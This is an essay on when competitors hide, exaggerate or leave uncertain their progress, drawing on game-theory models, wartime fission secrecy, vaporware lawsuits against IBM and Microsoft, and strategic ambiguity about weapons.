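An older, military reason for secrecy is that an enemy who expects a strong opponent will prepare for one. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) begins with China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders believed that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and they hid themselves and their equipment during the day. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack shattered it.

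China hid troops that might have deterred American forces from approaching its border, which is odd if it wanted to keep them away. Slantchev argues that an open deployment might not have deterred the Americans, and would then have exposed the troops to air attack and led the United States to put more into the war. Hiding the troops made a fight harder to avoid but improved China's chances of winning it.

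In Slantchev's model, a state makes a demand and its rival either accepts or fights. Before fighting, the rival can pay to arm, which is worthwhile only if the state is strong. A strong state therefore wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if bargaining fails. In equilibrium, it sometimes hides its strength by making the modest demand a weak state would make.

In an example with invented numbers, the rival thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state wins 80 per cent of wars against an unprepared rival and 60 per cent against a prepared one. A weak state wins 40 per cent against an unprepared rival and 35 per cent against a prepared one. Arming costs the rival a tenth of what is at stake, and war costs each side another tenth. The rival then arms if it thinks the state is more than one-third likely to be strong, and a strong state feigns weakness half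 the time.

Now suppose that arming would cut the strong state's chance of winning to 50 per cent. The state has more to gain from catching the rival unprepared, but it feigns weakness only a quarter of the time. The rival also has more to gain from arming, and now arms if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the state is strong. Deception becomes harder as it becomes more valuable, because the rival takes more precautions.

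China's case is most like a technology race when the leader is about to do something decisive, such as launch a product, because China had to keep its secret only until the battle began. A leader that is still years from finishing has to keep its secret for all that time.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise this kind of secrecy before there was a government programme. He had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In January 1939 he learned that German chemists had split uranium. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any evidence of this from Germany.

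Szilard's colleagues were doubtful. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, replied that 10 per cent was not a remote chance if they might die of it.

In March 1939 two Columbia teams found the neutrons and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, asking it to delay publication. Two days later, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard wanted to hold out, arguing that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy because the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. The head of the department decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding.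 Rabi had met a physicist in Illinois who knew the results, so Rabi assumed the news was out, but Szilard had told that physicist in confidence.

Szilard's group had meanwhile proposed a pact under which scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to help, but Joliot refused. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach the Germans anyway. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes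 (The Smyth Report)*, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the *Physical Review* had published an American letter sent in before all the Americans had joined.

Publication continued fairly freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee. According to APS News (2024), the editors of the *Physical Review* withheld papers during the war because they feared that German scientists could use them to build a bomb. By then, published papers had already reported that splitting uranium releases two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that splits. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge.

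The censors kept back some important results. Weart's list includes the finding that reactors could make plutonium and the British calculation that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. It also includes a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson in the spring of 1940 showing that carbon was a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If the American figure had been published, the Germans would have had good reason to check Bothe's.

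This is probably the best evidence that withholding papers slowed a rival, though it is hard to say by how much, because the German project was small and had other problems. The benefit came from withholding one useful number, since the Germans already knew that a race was possible.

### What rivals learn anyway

The censorship left a gap that other physicists could notice. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals in a library and found that articles on fission had stopped and that the field's leading physicists were no longer publishing on it. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. It is unclear how much the letter mattered, because Soviet intelligence already had reports from spies in Britain. A sudden silence is much more revealing than a habitual one,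 so a leader that wants to hide its best work would be wise to stop publishing before it has any, or to keep publishing lesser results.

Spies did more damage, and at least two of them supplied the American design that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed. After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists argued against secrecy altogether. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they held that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet scientists could discover the same facts and secrecy would delay them only slightly.

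Even a modest risk of leaks can cancel the gain from hiding. In the example with rates of 4, 1 and 2, the leader gets 0.83 of the prize on average by hiding and 0.8 with a patent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the method leaks at once and the follower can use it freely, the average from hiding also falls to 0.8. This comparison leaves out the costs that a licence would save.

A leader that hides its strength also gives up most of the chance to deter. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first nuclear test, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying that it was atomic. The vague remark does not seem to have impressed Stalin, who showed little interest and already knew about the project from his spies. Marshal Zhukov later recalled that Stalin spoke afterwards of speeding up the Soviet project.

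The most serious problem with hiding a lead is that rivals may speed up because they can't see how far ahead anyone is. In the summer of 1939, Szilard and his friends knew very little about German work on uranium, and they assumed the worst. The letter Einstein signed for President Roosevelt that August pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the American effort that followed, although Germany never came close to building one. Companies can react the same way. In 2022, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because it feared that a rival's chatbot would come out first.

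## The case for exaggerating: vaporware and early product announcements

A competitor that is behind has little to gain from publishing its results, and hiding them won't help it catch up, so it may do better to claim progress it hasn't made. If customers believe the claim, they may put off buying the leader's product, and if rivals believe it, they may stay out of the market. Either way, the competitor gains time to catch up. Soviet leaders made similar claims about their missiles in the late 1950s, but economists have mostly studied the tactic in the computer industry, where firms often announce products long before anyone can buy them. This is called preannouncement, and a preannounced product that arrives very late or never is called vaporware.

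### Making customers wait

An early announcement can hurt a competitor even if it is true. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied products, such as operating systems, that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. Suppose an established product has 40,000 users, 20,000 new customers arrive each month, and a better but incompatible product will launch in a month. New customers will choose the better product only if its network can match the old one's straight away.

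Without an announcement, this month's customers buy the old product, which then has 60,000 users by launch day. The newcomer can attract at most the 20,000 customers who arrive next. With an announcement, this month's customers wait, so the old product still has 40,000 users and the newcomer can attract 40,000 as well. The newcomer then takes over the market. The people who waited may be pleased, but the announcement can harm those who already own the old product, as *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) explains in its summary of the model. It can also harm later customers who would have preferred the old product.

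Some evidence suggests that customers do wait. Choi and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and Gandal, which found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

Farrell and Saloner assumed that every announcement was true. A firm whose product is a year away might get the same effect by promising to release it next month. In *Vaporware*, Levy (1996) works out when such a lie is profitable. In the model, two firms sell equivalent products, and one will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5. Only that firm knows the date. Customers want to join the network that is about to grow, so they buy from the upgrading firm in the period just before they expect the upgrade. A firm that won't be ready until date 5 can therefore attract them early by promising date 3. When date 3 passes without an upgrade, customers know that the firm misled them, but the network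 it has built still attracts buyers.

Customers' suspicions determine which firms lie. In one of Levy's equilibria, customers initially think the product is more likely than not to be ready at date 3, but if the firm missed a date, they would mostly suspect it of being the slowest type. The slowest firm lies because customers could suspect nothing worse than the truth. The firm that will be ready at date 4 tells the truth because customers who caught it lying would think it was the slowest. Levy describes successful vaporware as using up a reputation for honesty, so a firm that customers already distrust gains nothing from it.

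### Keeping rivals out

Bayus, Jain and Rao's *Truth or Consequences* (2001) models a firm that deliberately promises a product it won't deliver on time, so that rivals will not develop competing ones. Choi and colleagues object that the model simply assumes a false announcement harms the firm that makes it, without explaining how. The assumption matters because, without that harm, every firm would have a reason to make such announcements. In Haan's 2003 model of entry deterrence, which Choi and colleagues also describe, every firm claims to have an innovation, so rivals learn nothing from the claims.

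Rivals can also infer from an announcement that the firm thinks the market is worth entering. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, Ofek and Turut (2013) consider an established firm and a possible entrant, each with a private estimate of the size of the market for a new product. The established firm can announce a product to scare the entrant with the prospect of competition, or stay silent so that the entrant suspects the market is poor. The better choice depends on how good the established firm is at forecasting.

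In an example with invented numbers, the market is equally likely to be good or worthless. Entering costs the rival 3. In a good market, the rival earns 10 alone, or 4 if the established firm is there too. Suppose first that the established firm is known to be unable to forecast the market, so its plans give the rival no information about it. If the rival is sure that the firm is coming, it expects to earn half of 4, or 2, which is less than the cost of entering, so it stays out. It also stays out if it is more than two-thirds sure, so the firm can sometimes bluff and still deter it.

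Now suppose that the firm's forecasts are right nine times in ten and that it develops the product only when its forecast is good. A believable announcement then raises the chance of a good market to 90 per cent, and the rival enters because it expects to earn 3.6. If the firm always keeps quiet, the rival expects to earn only 2.3 and stays out, because the firm will probably already be in the market if the market is good.

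Ofek and Turut find that when customers' reactions matter little, poor forecasters announce products they may have no intention of developing, while good forecasters stay silent even about products they are developing, which the paper calls suddenware. When an early announcement would greatly increase demand, good forecasters announce truthfully. This result doesn't depend on a penalty for lying, because a good forecaster with no plans to develop a product can discourage entry by saying nothing.

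Even a firm with a real product may have reason not to announce it early. In Gerlach's 2004 model, an entrant's announcement may lead the established firm to cut its prices and sell to customers before the new product arrives. A firm that is bluffing runs the same risk and has no product coming to make up for it.

### How much bluffing a rival will tolerate

Bluffs work only if enough of the announcements that rivals hear are true. Suppose that half of competitors are truly ahead and all of these announce it, while a share b of the laggards announce it too. The chance that an announcement is true is then

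0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5b) = 1 / (1 + b).

If a rival quits only when it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other side is ahead, bluffing stops working once b, the share of laggards that bluff, exceeds 0.25. At that limit, 62.5 per cent of competitors announce a lead, and four in five of those announcements are true. If more laggards bluff, rivals stop quitting, even when the other side really is ahead.

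The limit on bluffing is tighter when fewer competitors are ahead or rivals are harder to convince. If only one competitor in five is ahead, at most one laggard in sixteen can bluff. If half are ahead but rivals need to be 90 per cent sure, at most one laggard in nine can.

No single laggard has a reason to respect the limit, so if bluffing carries no penalty, rivals ignore announcements. Suppose instead that a laggard gains 10 if its rival quits and loses 4 in reputation whenever it bluffs, whether or not the bluff works. If fewer than a quarter of laggards bluffed, rivals would always quit and more laggards would want to bluff. If more than a quarter did, rivals would never quit and bluffing would leave laggards worse off. The share therefore settles at a quarter, where rivals are indifferent between quitting and staying. They quit after 40 per cent of announcements, so the average gain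 from a bluff is 4, equal to the loss in reputation.

Raising the penalty for a bluff to 6 does not reduce bluffing in this example. A quarter of laggards still bluff, but rivals now quit after 60 per cent of announcements. The higher penalty makes announcements more persuasive, which helps the true leaders. Bluffing stops only when the penalty exceeds 10.

### What a lie costs

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that lies about one product risks losing sales of the next. The firm releases two products in turn and knows before each launch whether the product is good or poor. Its announcements are cheap talk, so customers would ignore them if there were only one product. With two, customers it misled about the first can refuse to wait for the second.

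The threat of losing customers' trust deters able firms more than weak ones. Suppose an able firm has an 80 per cent chance of developing a good product each time, and a weak firm has a 20 per cent chance. A good product earns 12 if customers wait for it and 4 if they don't, while a poor one earns 2 if they wait and nothing otherwise. Being trusted next time is therefore worth 8 if the next product is good and 2 if it is poor, which averages 6.8 for an able firm and 3.2 for a weak one. If firms value profits from the second product half as much as profits from the first, these figures fall to 3.4 and 1.6. Lying about a poor first product earns 2, so only weak firms gain by lying.

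Customers know this, but they can still learn from the announcements. Half of all products are good, nine firms in ten claim to have a good first product, and 56 per cent of those claims are true. Customers who will wait only if they are at least 53 per cent sure that a product is good will therefore wait if it is announced as good, but not if they hear nothing. A firm that admits to a poor product loses sales now but shows that it is capable, so customers wait for its next one. Choi and colleagues conclude that announcements leave customers better off on average, even though some are lies, provided that customers understand who has a reason to lie.

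The result depends on firms caring enough about the next product. If firms in the example valued the second product at only a quarter of its face value, the able ones would lie too. Firms in a technology race may be tempted in the same way, since a firm that expects the winner to take everything has little reason to protect its reputation.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) assumes that bigger lies are more costly, because of penalties on discovery, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. Suppose that progress x runs from 0 to 1 and that the cost of a lie is five times the square of its size, so that overstating x by 0.1 costs 0.05 and overstating it by 0.2 costs 0.2. In equilibrium, most competitors overstate their progress by about 0.1. A competitor at 0.5 claims 0.6, and the audience discounts the claim and correctly estimates 0.5. If the competitor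 honestly claimed 0.5, the audience would estimate 0.4. Over most of the scale, competitors therefore bear the cost of lying without misleading the audience.

The discounting fails near the top of the scale, because nobody can claim progress above 1. In the example, every competitor above about 0.84 claims to have finished, and the audience estimates each one's progress at 0.92. A competitor that has finished therefore gets no more credit than one with about a sixth of the work left, unless it can offer proof or a costly signal.

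A firm that exaggerates its progress is much more likely to be exposed if it promises a launch date, because anyone can check whether the product has arrived. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed product launch deadlines, and found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25 per cent on average. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that vaporware now harms firms after the fact because customers and media are watchful. A firm can reduce the risk by leaving out the date, but customers then have less reason to wait for the product.

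### IBM's "phantom computers"

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of compatible computers, about a year before it delivered the first one. IBM dominated the industry, but a much smaller company, Control Data, had built the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. In August IBM announced that System/360 would include a machine in the same class, but it did not deliver one until 1967.

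Control Data sued IBM in December 1968, accusing it of marketing "paper machines and phantom computers" to stop customers from ordering the 6600. As part of a settlement in January 1973, IBM sold Control Data a data-processing subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether IBM had misled anyone. IBM did eventually build the machine, so the dispute was about what IBM knew in 1964.

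The Justice Department brought its own case against IBM in January 1969, accusing it, among other things, of announcing System/360 prematurely to hurt competitors. It dropped the case in 1982. Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM, defended early announcements in a 1983 book with two colleagues. Choi and colleagues quote them as arguing that truthful announcements help customers and that only deliberate falsehood could harm competition. They thought deliberate falsehood very unlikely, because a firm that broke its promises would soon lose credibility and sales. In Farrell and Saloner's model, however, even a truthful announcement can lead a market to adopt the wrong technology. And in Choi and colleagues' model, weaker firms lie even though they know it will hurt their reputation.

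### The Microsoft settlement

Vaporware came before the courts again in the 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, began investigating Microsoft in 1990. According to Microsoft, one question was whether the company had announced a nonexistent version of its operating system to dissuade computer makers from licensing a competitor's. The commissioners deadlocked, and the Justice Department took over. In July 1994 the department filed a complaint about Microsoft's licensing practices and a proposed settlement, neither of which covered vaporware.

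Federal judge Stanley Sporkin had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. Lawyers for anonymous opponents of the settlement submitted a brief (Reback, Creighton and colleagues, 1995). They consulted Garth Saloner, Farrell's co-author, on its economic arguments. At a hearing in January 1995, Sporkin asked whether a true announcement could become unlawful if the firm secretly meant it to defeat a competitor.

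The Department of Justice said in its *Memorandum of the United States of America in Response to the Court's Inquiries Concerning "Vaporware"* (1995) that preannouncements are illegal only if the firm knows they are false and they help it gain, keep or use market power. Intent to take sales from rivals was not enough, because every vigorous competitor has it. The department cited a 1978 ruling in favour of IBM, where the court found nothing knowingly false in an announcement, and a 1953 case where a company escaped liability although it never released the product. It knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement affected the market enough to break the law.

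Sporkin rejected the settlement on 14 February 1995. In his *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he complained that the government had repeatedly refused to tell him what it had investigated and found. One of his reasons for rejecting the settlement was that it did nothing about anticompetitive practices that Microsoft said it would continue, of which vaporware had troubled him most. The appeal court reversed the decision in June without deciding whether Microsoft had practised vaporware. It held that a judge reviewing a settlement may not reject it over accusations that the government chose not to make, and it sent the case to a different judge.

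American antitrust law does little to restrain the competitors with the most reason to bluff. It applies mainly to firms that have market power or are close to getting it, and a small firm that is behind usually has none. Such a firm may have more to fear from securities law if it has misled investors.

### Late products and false promises

Many products are late because of honest misjudgements. Orrison's *Comment* (1997), a response to Levy, begins with the problem of defining "vaporware", because Levy uses the word for both honest announcements that turn out wrong and deliberate lies. In its memorandum, the Justice Department also found no single accepted meaning. It quoted a 1993 dictionary of computer jargon that counted Apple's System 7 as vaporware "for a while" because the operating system came out two years late.

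Bayus and colleagues examined 123 important software products that firms had announced before launch between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 per cent came out more than three months late. This is good evidence that launch dates were unreliable, but honest delays could account for most of the lateness. In 1995 the Standish Group, a research firm, surveyed 8,000 American software projects and found that 84 per cent failed to finish on time, on budget and with all their planned features. That measure counts more than lateness, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that software projects often went wrong without any intention to deceive. But a count of late launches can miss the worst vaporware, products that were never released.

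Courts try to separate lies from mistakes by asking what the firm believed. Under the legal treatise that the Justice Department relied on, an announcement would be protected if the firm sincerely and reasonably expected to deliver. Internal schedules and emails can settle that question, but outsiders rarely see them unless somebody sues.

Economists can instead check whether delays are more common among firms that would gain more from lying. Ofek and Turut's model, for example, predicts more vaporware from firms that are poor at forecasting demand. But those firms may also be poor at forecasting their own schedules. Choi and colleagues' model has a similar problem, because the weak firms with the most reason to lie are also the most likely to fail to deliver on an honest announcement.

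A third approach is to look at what the firm had committed when it made the announcement. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, compared share prices after different kinds of preannouncement. Investors rewarded announcements that came with evidence and would be hard to reverse, and ignored those the firm could easily take back. A bluffing firm that wants investors to believe it therefore has to spend money first. A lack of evidence doesn't show that a firm is lying, however, since an honest firm may have nothing to show yet.

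## The case for keeping rivals uncertain

A competitor that neither confirms nor denies its progress makes no claim that anyone can disprove, unlike one that exaggerates. Rivals that think it might be strong may treat it with some of the caution they would show a strong competitor. Most of the theory is about weapons, because governments have used this strategic ambiguity more openly than companies have. Israel, for example, neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

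### How silence protects the unarmed

Suppose a challenger faces 100 countries, of which 40 have a powerful weapon. The challenger can't tell which, and it moves against a country only if it puts the chance that the country is armed below 30 per cent. If all 100 stay silent, it puts the chance at 40 per cent for each and leaves them all alone. The 60 unarmed countries get the protection of a weapon without paying for one. Compulsory inspection would expose them, and the challenger would move against all 60.

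The armed countries gain nothing from inspection, because silence already protects them too. But this works only if most of them stay silent. If 15 prove that they are armed, perhaps to impress voters at home, only 25 of the remaining 85 countries have the weapon, or just over 29 per cent, so the challenger moves against every silent country. The 25 then have good reason to show their weapons as well, and this unravelling exposes the unarmed as surely as inspection would.

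Silence would also fail if only 25 of the 100 were armed to begin with. The challenger would move against all 100, including the 25 that could have deterred it by proving they were armed.

### Why ambiguity can reduce arming

Inspections affect whether countries decide to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may develop weapons and a big power that may attack it. They assume that inspections cost almost nothing and are never wrong, so the small power has only strategic reasons to refuse them. They find that ambiguity can benefit both sides, because a country that can deter attack by creating doubt has less reason to build the weapon.

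In an invented example, a weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time. A country that the challenger moves against loses 10 if unarmed and 2 if armed. Under compulsory inspection, a country that doesn't try to arm loses 10 for certain. One that tries spends 2 and still has a 50% chance of losing 10, so its average loss is 7. Every country therefore tries, and half end up armed.

Without inspection, the armed share settles at 30 per cent, and the challenger moves half the time. If the share were 40 per cent, the challenger would never move, so no country would pay for a programme. Every country would try to arm if the share were below 30 per cent, because the challenger would always move. At 30 per cent, a country loses 5 on average whether or not it tries to arm. Compared with inspection, ambiguity cuts the armed share from 50 to 30 per cent and the average loss from 7 to 5.

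The challenger may also benefit from ambiguity. Suppose it gains 3 by moving against an unarmed country and ends up 7 worse off than doing nothing if it moves against an armed one, which is consistent with its 30 per cent threshold. Inspection lets it identify the unarmed countries, but it also faces more armed ones. If it loses 10 for each armed country, its average loss per country is 3 under ambiguity and 3.5 under inspection. If it loses only 5 for each, the average losses are 1.5 and 1, and it prefers inspection.

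Baliga and Sjöström accept the usual case for inspections when weapons are very expensive. In the example, if the programme cost more than 5, no country would arm even under inspection, so the challenger could safely insist on it. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and a big power that would act on the information does better with inspections. Ambiguity helps every type of big power only when the cost is between these extremes.

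### Why armed countries stay silent

An armed country may stay silent about its weapons even when the challenger moves half the time and proving its strength would seem to help. Baliga and Sjöström explain this silence by pointing out that inspectors can verify weapons but not intentions. In their model, there is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning more likely to do something very harmful with the weapons, such as share them with terrorists. The big power might leave an ordinary armed state alone but attack a crazy one. A crazy leader also values keeping the weapons more, so he has more to gain from any display that might prevent an attack. The big power therefore treats a voluntary display as evidence of craziness, and ordinary leaders avoid making one.

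Without that fear, armed states in the model would always reveal their weapons. Even with it, the model has another equilibrium in which armed states reveal their weapons and the big power takes silence as a sign of weakness, so the outcome depends heavily on what the two sides expect. To illustrate the fear, Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who told visiting American scientists that reporting that his country had nuclear weapons "may cause the U.S. to act against us".

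### Asking for inspections

In another version of the model, the big power can send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. The message is cheap talk, but it can still be informative. Doves don't want to attack and hawks would attack anyway, so neither needs an inspection. Opportunists would attack only an unarmed country, so they want to know whether the small power is armed. In equilibrium, the opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message that in effect demands inspections, even though it leads the small power to arm. All other types send a conciliatory message, which makes the small power less likely to arm but leaves the big power unsure whether it has weapons.

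The conciliatory message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough, because hawks send it too. With the numbers above, hawks must be less common than doves. The big power never does worse in this equilibrium than under full disclosure, since it can always demand inspections. The small power may do worse, because some of the more aggressive opportunists send the conciliatory message and then attack a country that turns out to be armed, when proof of its weapons would have deterred them.

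### Arms levels that rivals can't predict

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets. Each invests in its military, then they bargain, and they go to war if they fail to agree. The paper shows that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The result helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

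*Investing in Failure*, a later draft paper by Meirowitz and Ramsay, illustrates the incentive with a simple game. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1, and an outside body proposes that each take half. War follows if either refuses. Suppose arming costs 0.18. In a war between an armed and an unarmed country, the armed one gets 0.7 and the other 0.1. Two armed countries get 0.2 each, and two unarmed ones get 0.4 each. Unarmed countries accept the split, while armed ones refuse it in the hope that the other side is unarmed.

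If a country knew that its rival was unarmed, it would arm, because raising its payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 would more than cover the cost. If it knew that its rival was armed, it would stay unarmed, because raising its payoff from 0.1 to 0.2 would not cover the cost. Two countries that reason alike therefore can't both be predictable. Each arms with a probability of 20 per cent, and 36 per cent of disputes end in war. Each gets 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if both could guarantee to stay unarmed. But a country that ended the uncertainty by showing that it was unarmed would only encourage the other to arm.

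Attempts to reduce rivals' uncertainty can also lead them to arm more. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) finds that direct peace talks can make war less likely for any given level of arms, partly because they help armed countries settle. But this makes arming less risky, so countries arm more, and in some cases the overall risk of war rises. A mediator whose only task is to settle the dispute can avoid this problem.

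### When showing strength beats silence

The case for silence is weaker when a rival is deciding how much to invest. In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, Paarporn and Brown (2022) study a game in which two players divide their resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. One player's resources are either high or low. Its rival doesn't know which, and must decide how many resources to buy. Before learning its own strength, the first player chooses a policy for what to tell the rival. It must report high resources truthfully, but it can choose how often to bluff when they are low.

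Suppose a player has resources of either 1.2 or 0.5, with a 40 per cent chance of 1.2, and competes for total winnings of 1 against a rival that pays 0.5 for each unit of resources it buys. Paarporn and Brown's formulas give the player an average of 0.44 if it says nothing. If it always tells the truth, it averages 0.61, because the rival buys nothing when it knows it faces a strong opponent. The player's best policy is to claim high resources in 27 per cent of the cases where they are low, which is as often as it can bluff and still have the rival give up. This raises its average to 0.72. With other values, the best policy can nearly double the player's average compared with silence.

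The bluffing part of this result is hard to apply because the player must stick to its chosen rate of bluffing even after learning its strength. Otherwise its claims are only cheap talk. Truthful disclosure is more realistic, since a strong player may be able to prove its strength.

The first player does better by staying silent when the rival's costs are low. If each unit costs the rival 0.3, the rival invests even against a strong opponent, and the first player averages 0.342 by saying nothing and 0.334 by telling the truth. If a unit costs more than about 0.64, the rival stays out without being told anything. Disclosure therefore helps when proof of the first player's strength would keep the rival out but the mere possibility of strength would not.

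### Rivals that assume the worst

A rival that can't see how strong its opponent is may prepare for the worst. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two states that keep building weapons until neither could gain a winning advantage before the other noticed. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons as the defender. If a state can add one weapon unnoticed, both stop at three, since four against three isn't enough. If it could add two, both would stop at five. Secrecy therefore makes both sides pay for more weapons, as it seems to have done in several Cold War arms programmes.

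Uncertainty can also lead a rival to attack by mistake. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a summary of work with Alexandre Debs, Monteiro argues that a state won't try for a large and rapid gain in power if its rivals can see every military investment, because it knows they would attack first, so peace always prevails. Using the same model, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that better detection reduces both the risk of preventive war and the share of such wars that are mistaken.

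Debs and Monteiro find nearly the opposite of Baliga and Sjöström. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist attacks weak countries, so exposure gives those countries a reason to arm. Debs and Monteiro's state instead attacks a country that is about to become strong, which makes exposure a reason not to arm. Whether ambiguity keeps the peace therefore depends largely on whether rivals are more tempted by weakness or more alarmed by growing strength.

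Iraq is the standard example of the danger of keeping rivals uncertain. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the country had no weapons of mass destruction, but as Baliga and Sjöström recount, he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, reports that Debs and Monteiro consider the invasion an "accidental" preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival that isn't arming.

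A country may also have one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) finds that whether ambiguity can be an equilibrium in this case depends on how hawkish each adversary is and how good its intelligence is.

### When proof is cheap

In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) argues that strong and weak states may both hide their capabilities even when proving them would take no money or effort. But strong competitors may not stay silent for long if they can easily prove their strength, and Lindsey observes that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to reveal what their forces can do.

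One reason to keep rivals uncertain is that some capabilities stop working once an enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover even part of the ability. Green and Long recommend hiding a capability that is unique and easy to counter, and revealing one that is neither if the enemy is likely to respond slowly.

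A state can compromise by revealing that a technology works while hiding how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, but apparently fed it false information about how they did so. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. The Soviets could be fairly sure of American strength, which may have helped deter them, while remaining uncertain only about the method.

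### Ambiguity in a technology race

In a military stand-off, an unarmed country gets what it wants if doubt about its weapons stops the challenger from acting. In a technology race, a competitor with no results still has to produce some, so doubt can only give it more time. It also has less to fear from exposure, since a rival that discovers its weakness may relax. Strong competitors often want to prove their strength to investors and customers. As with the 15 countries that showed their weapons, each one that does so makes those that stay silent look weaker.

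Like disclosure, ambiguity works best before a rival has made its large investments. For example, a large manufacturer may be deciding whether to build a factory for the current battery design without knowing whether a small company has a much better one. If the manufacturer waits because of this uncertainty, the small company gains time. But if the manufacturer can afford a crash programme to develop a better battery of its own, the uncertainty may prompt it to start one. In that case, the small company would have done better to appear to have no better battery.

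A government developing technology with military uses is closer to the stand-off, because rivals could respond to a known lead with sabotage or sanctions and to known weakness with pressure. It also has no customers asking for a demonstration, so it can keep rivals uncertain for longer than most companies can.

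## Does news of a lead discourage rivals or spur them on?

Revealing a lead works best if rivals give up when they hear of it, while the case for hiding one assumes that they would try harder. In *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, Jansen (1999) says a firm's early success can discourage rivals, which he calls the strategic effect, but can also make them more hopeful about their own projects, which he calls the informational effect. The announcement of a pending patent can have this second effect. Jansen's example is IBM's 1986 breakthrough in superconductivity, which set off a race to improve on it.

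### The size of the lead

Suppose the first firm to finish earns 10, the second earns nothing, and the follower still has to spend 3. The follower will continue only if its chance of winning is at least 30 per cent. It will therefore stay in the race if news of the lead cuts its chance from 50 to 35 per cent, but drop out if the news cuts it to 25 per cent.

Even a tiny lead can make a rival drop out if the rival can never overtake. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues consider research that would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. A firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and one firm starts slightly earlier. If both continue, the leader will be the first to reach the point where finishing is worthwhile even against a rival, and from then on it will never quit. The follower foresees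 this and drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

The follower has more reason to stay in the race if the research has several stages, because it might finish the first stage before the leader does and force the leader out. It may also stay if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, since it could then overtake before the leader responds. Publishing its own results doesn't help the leader learn of the follower's progress any sooner.

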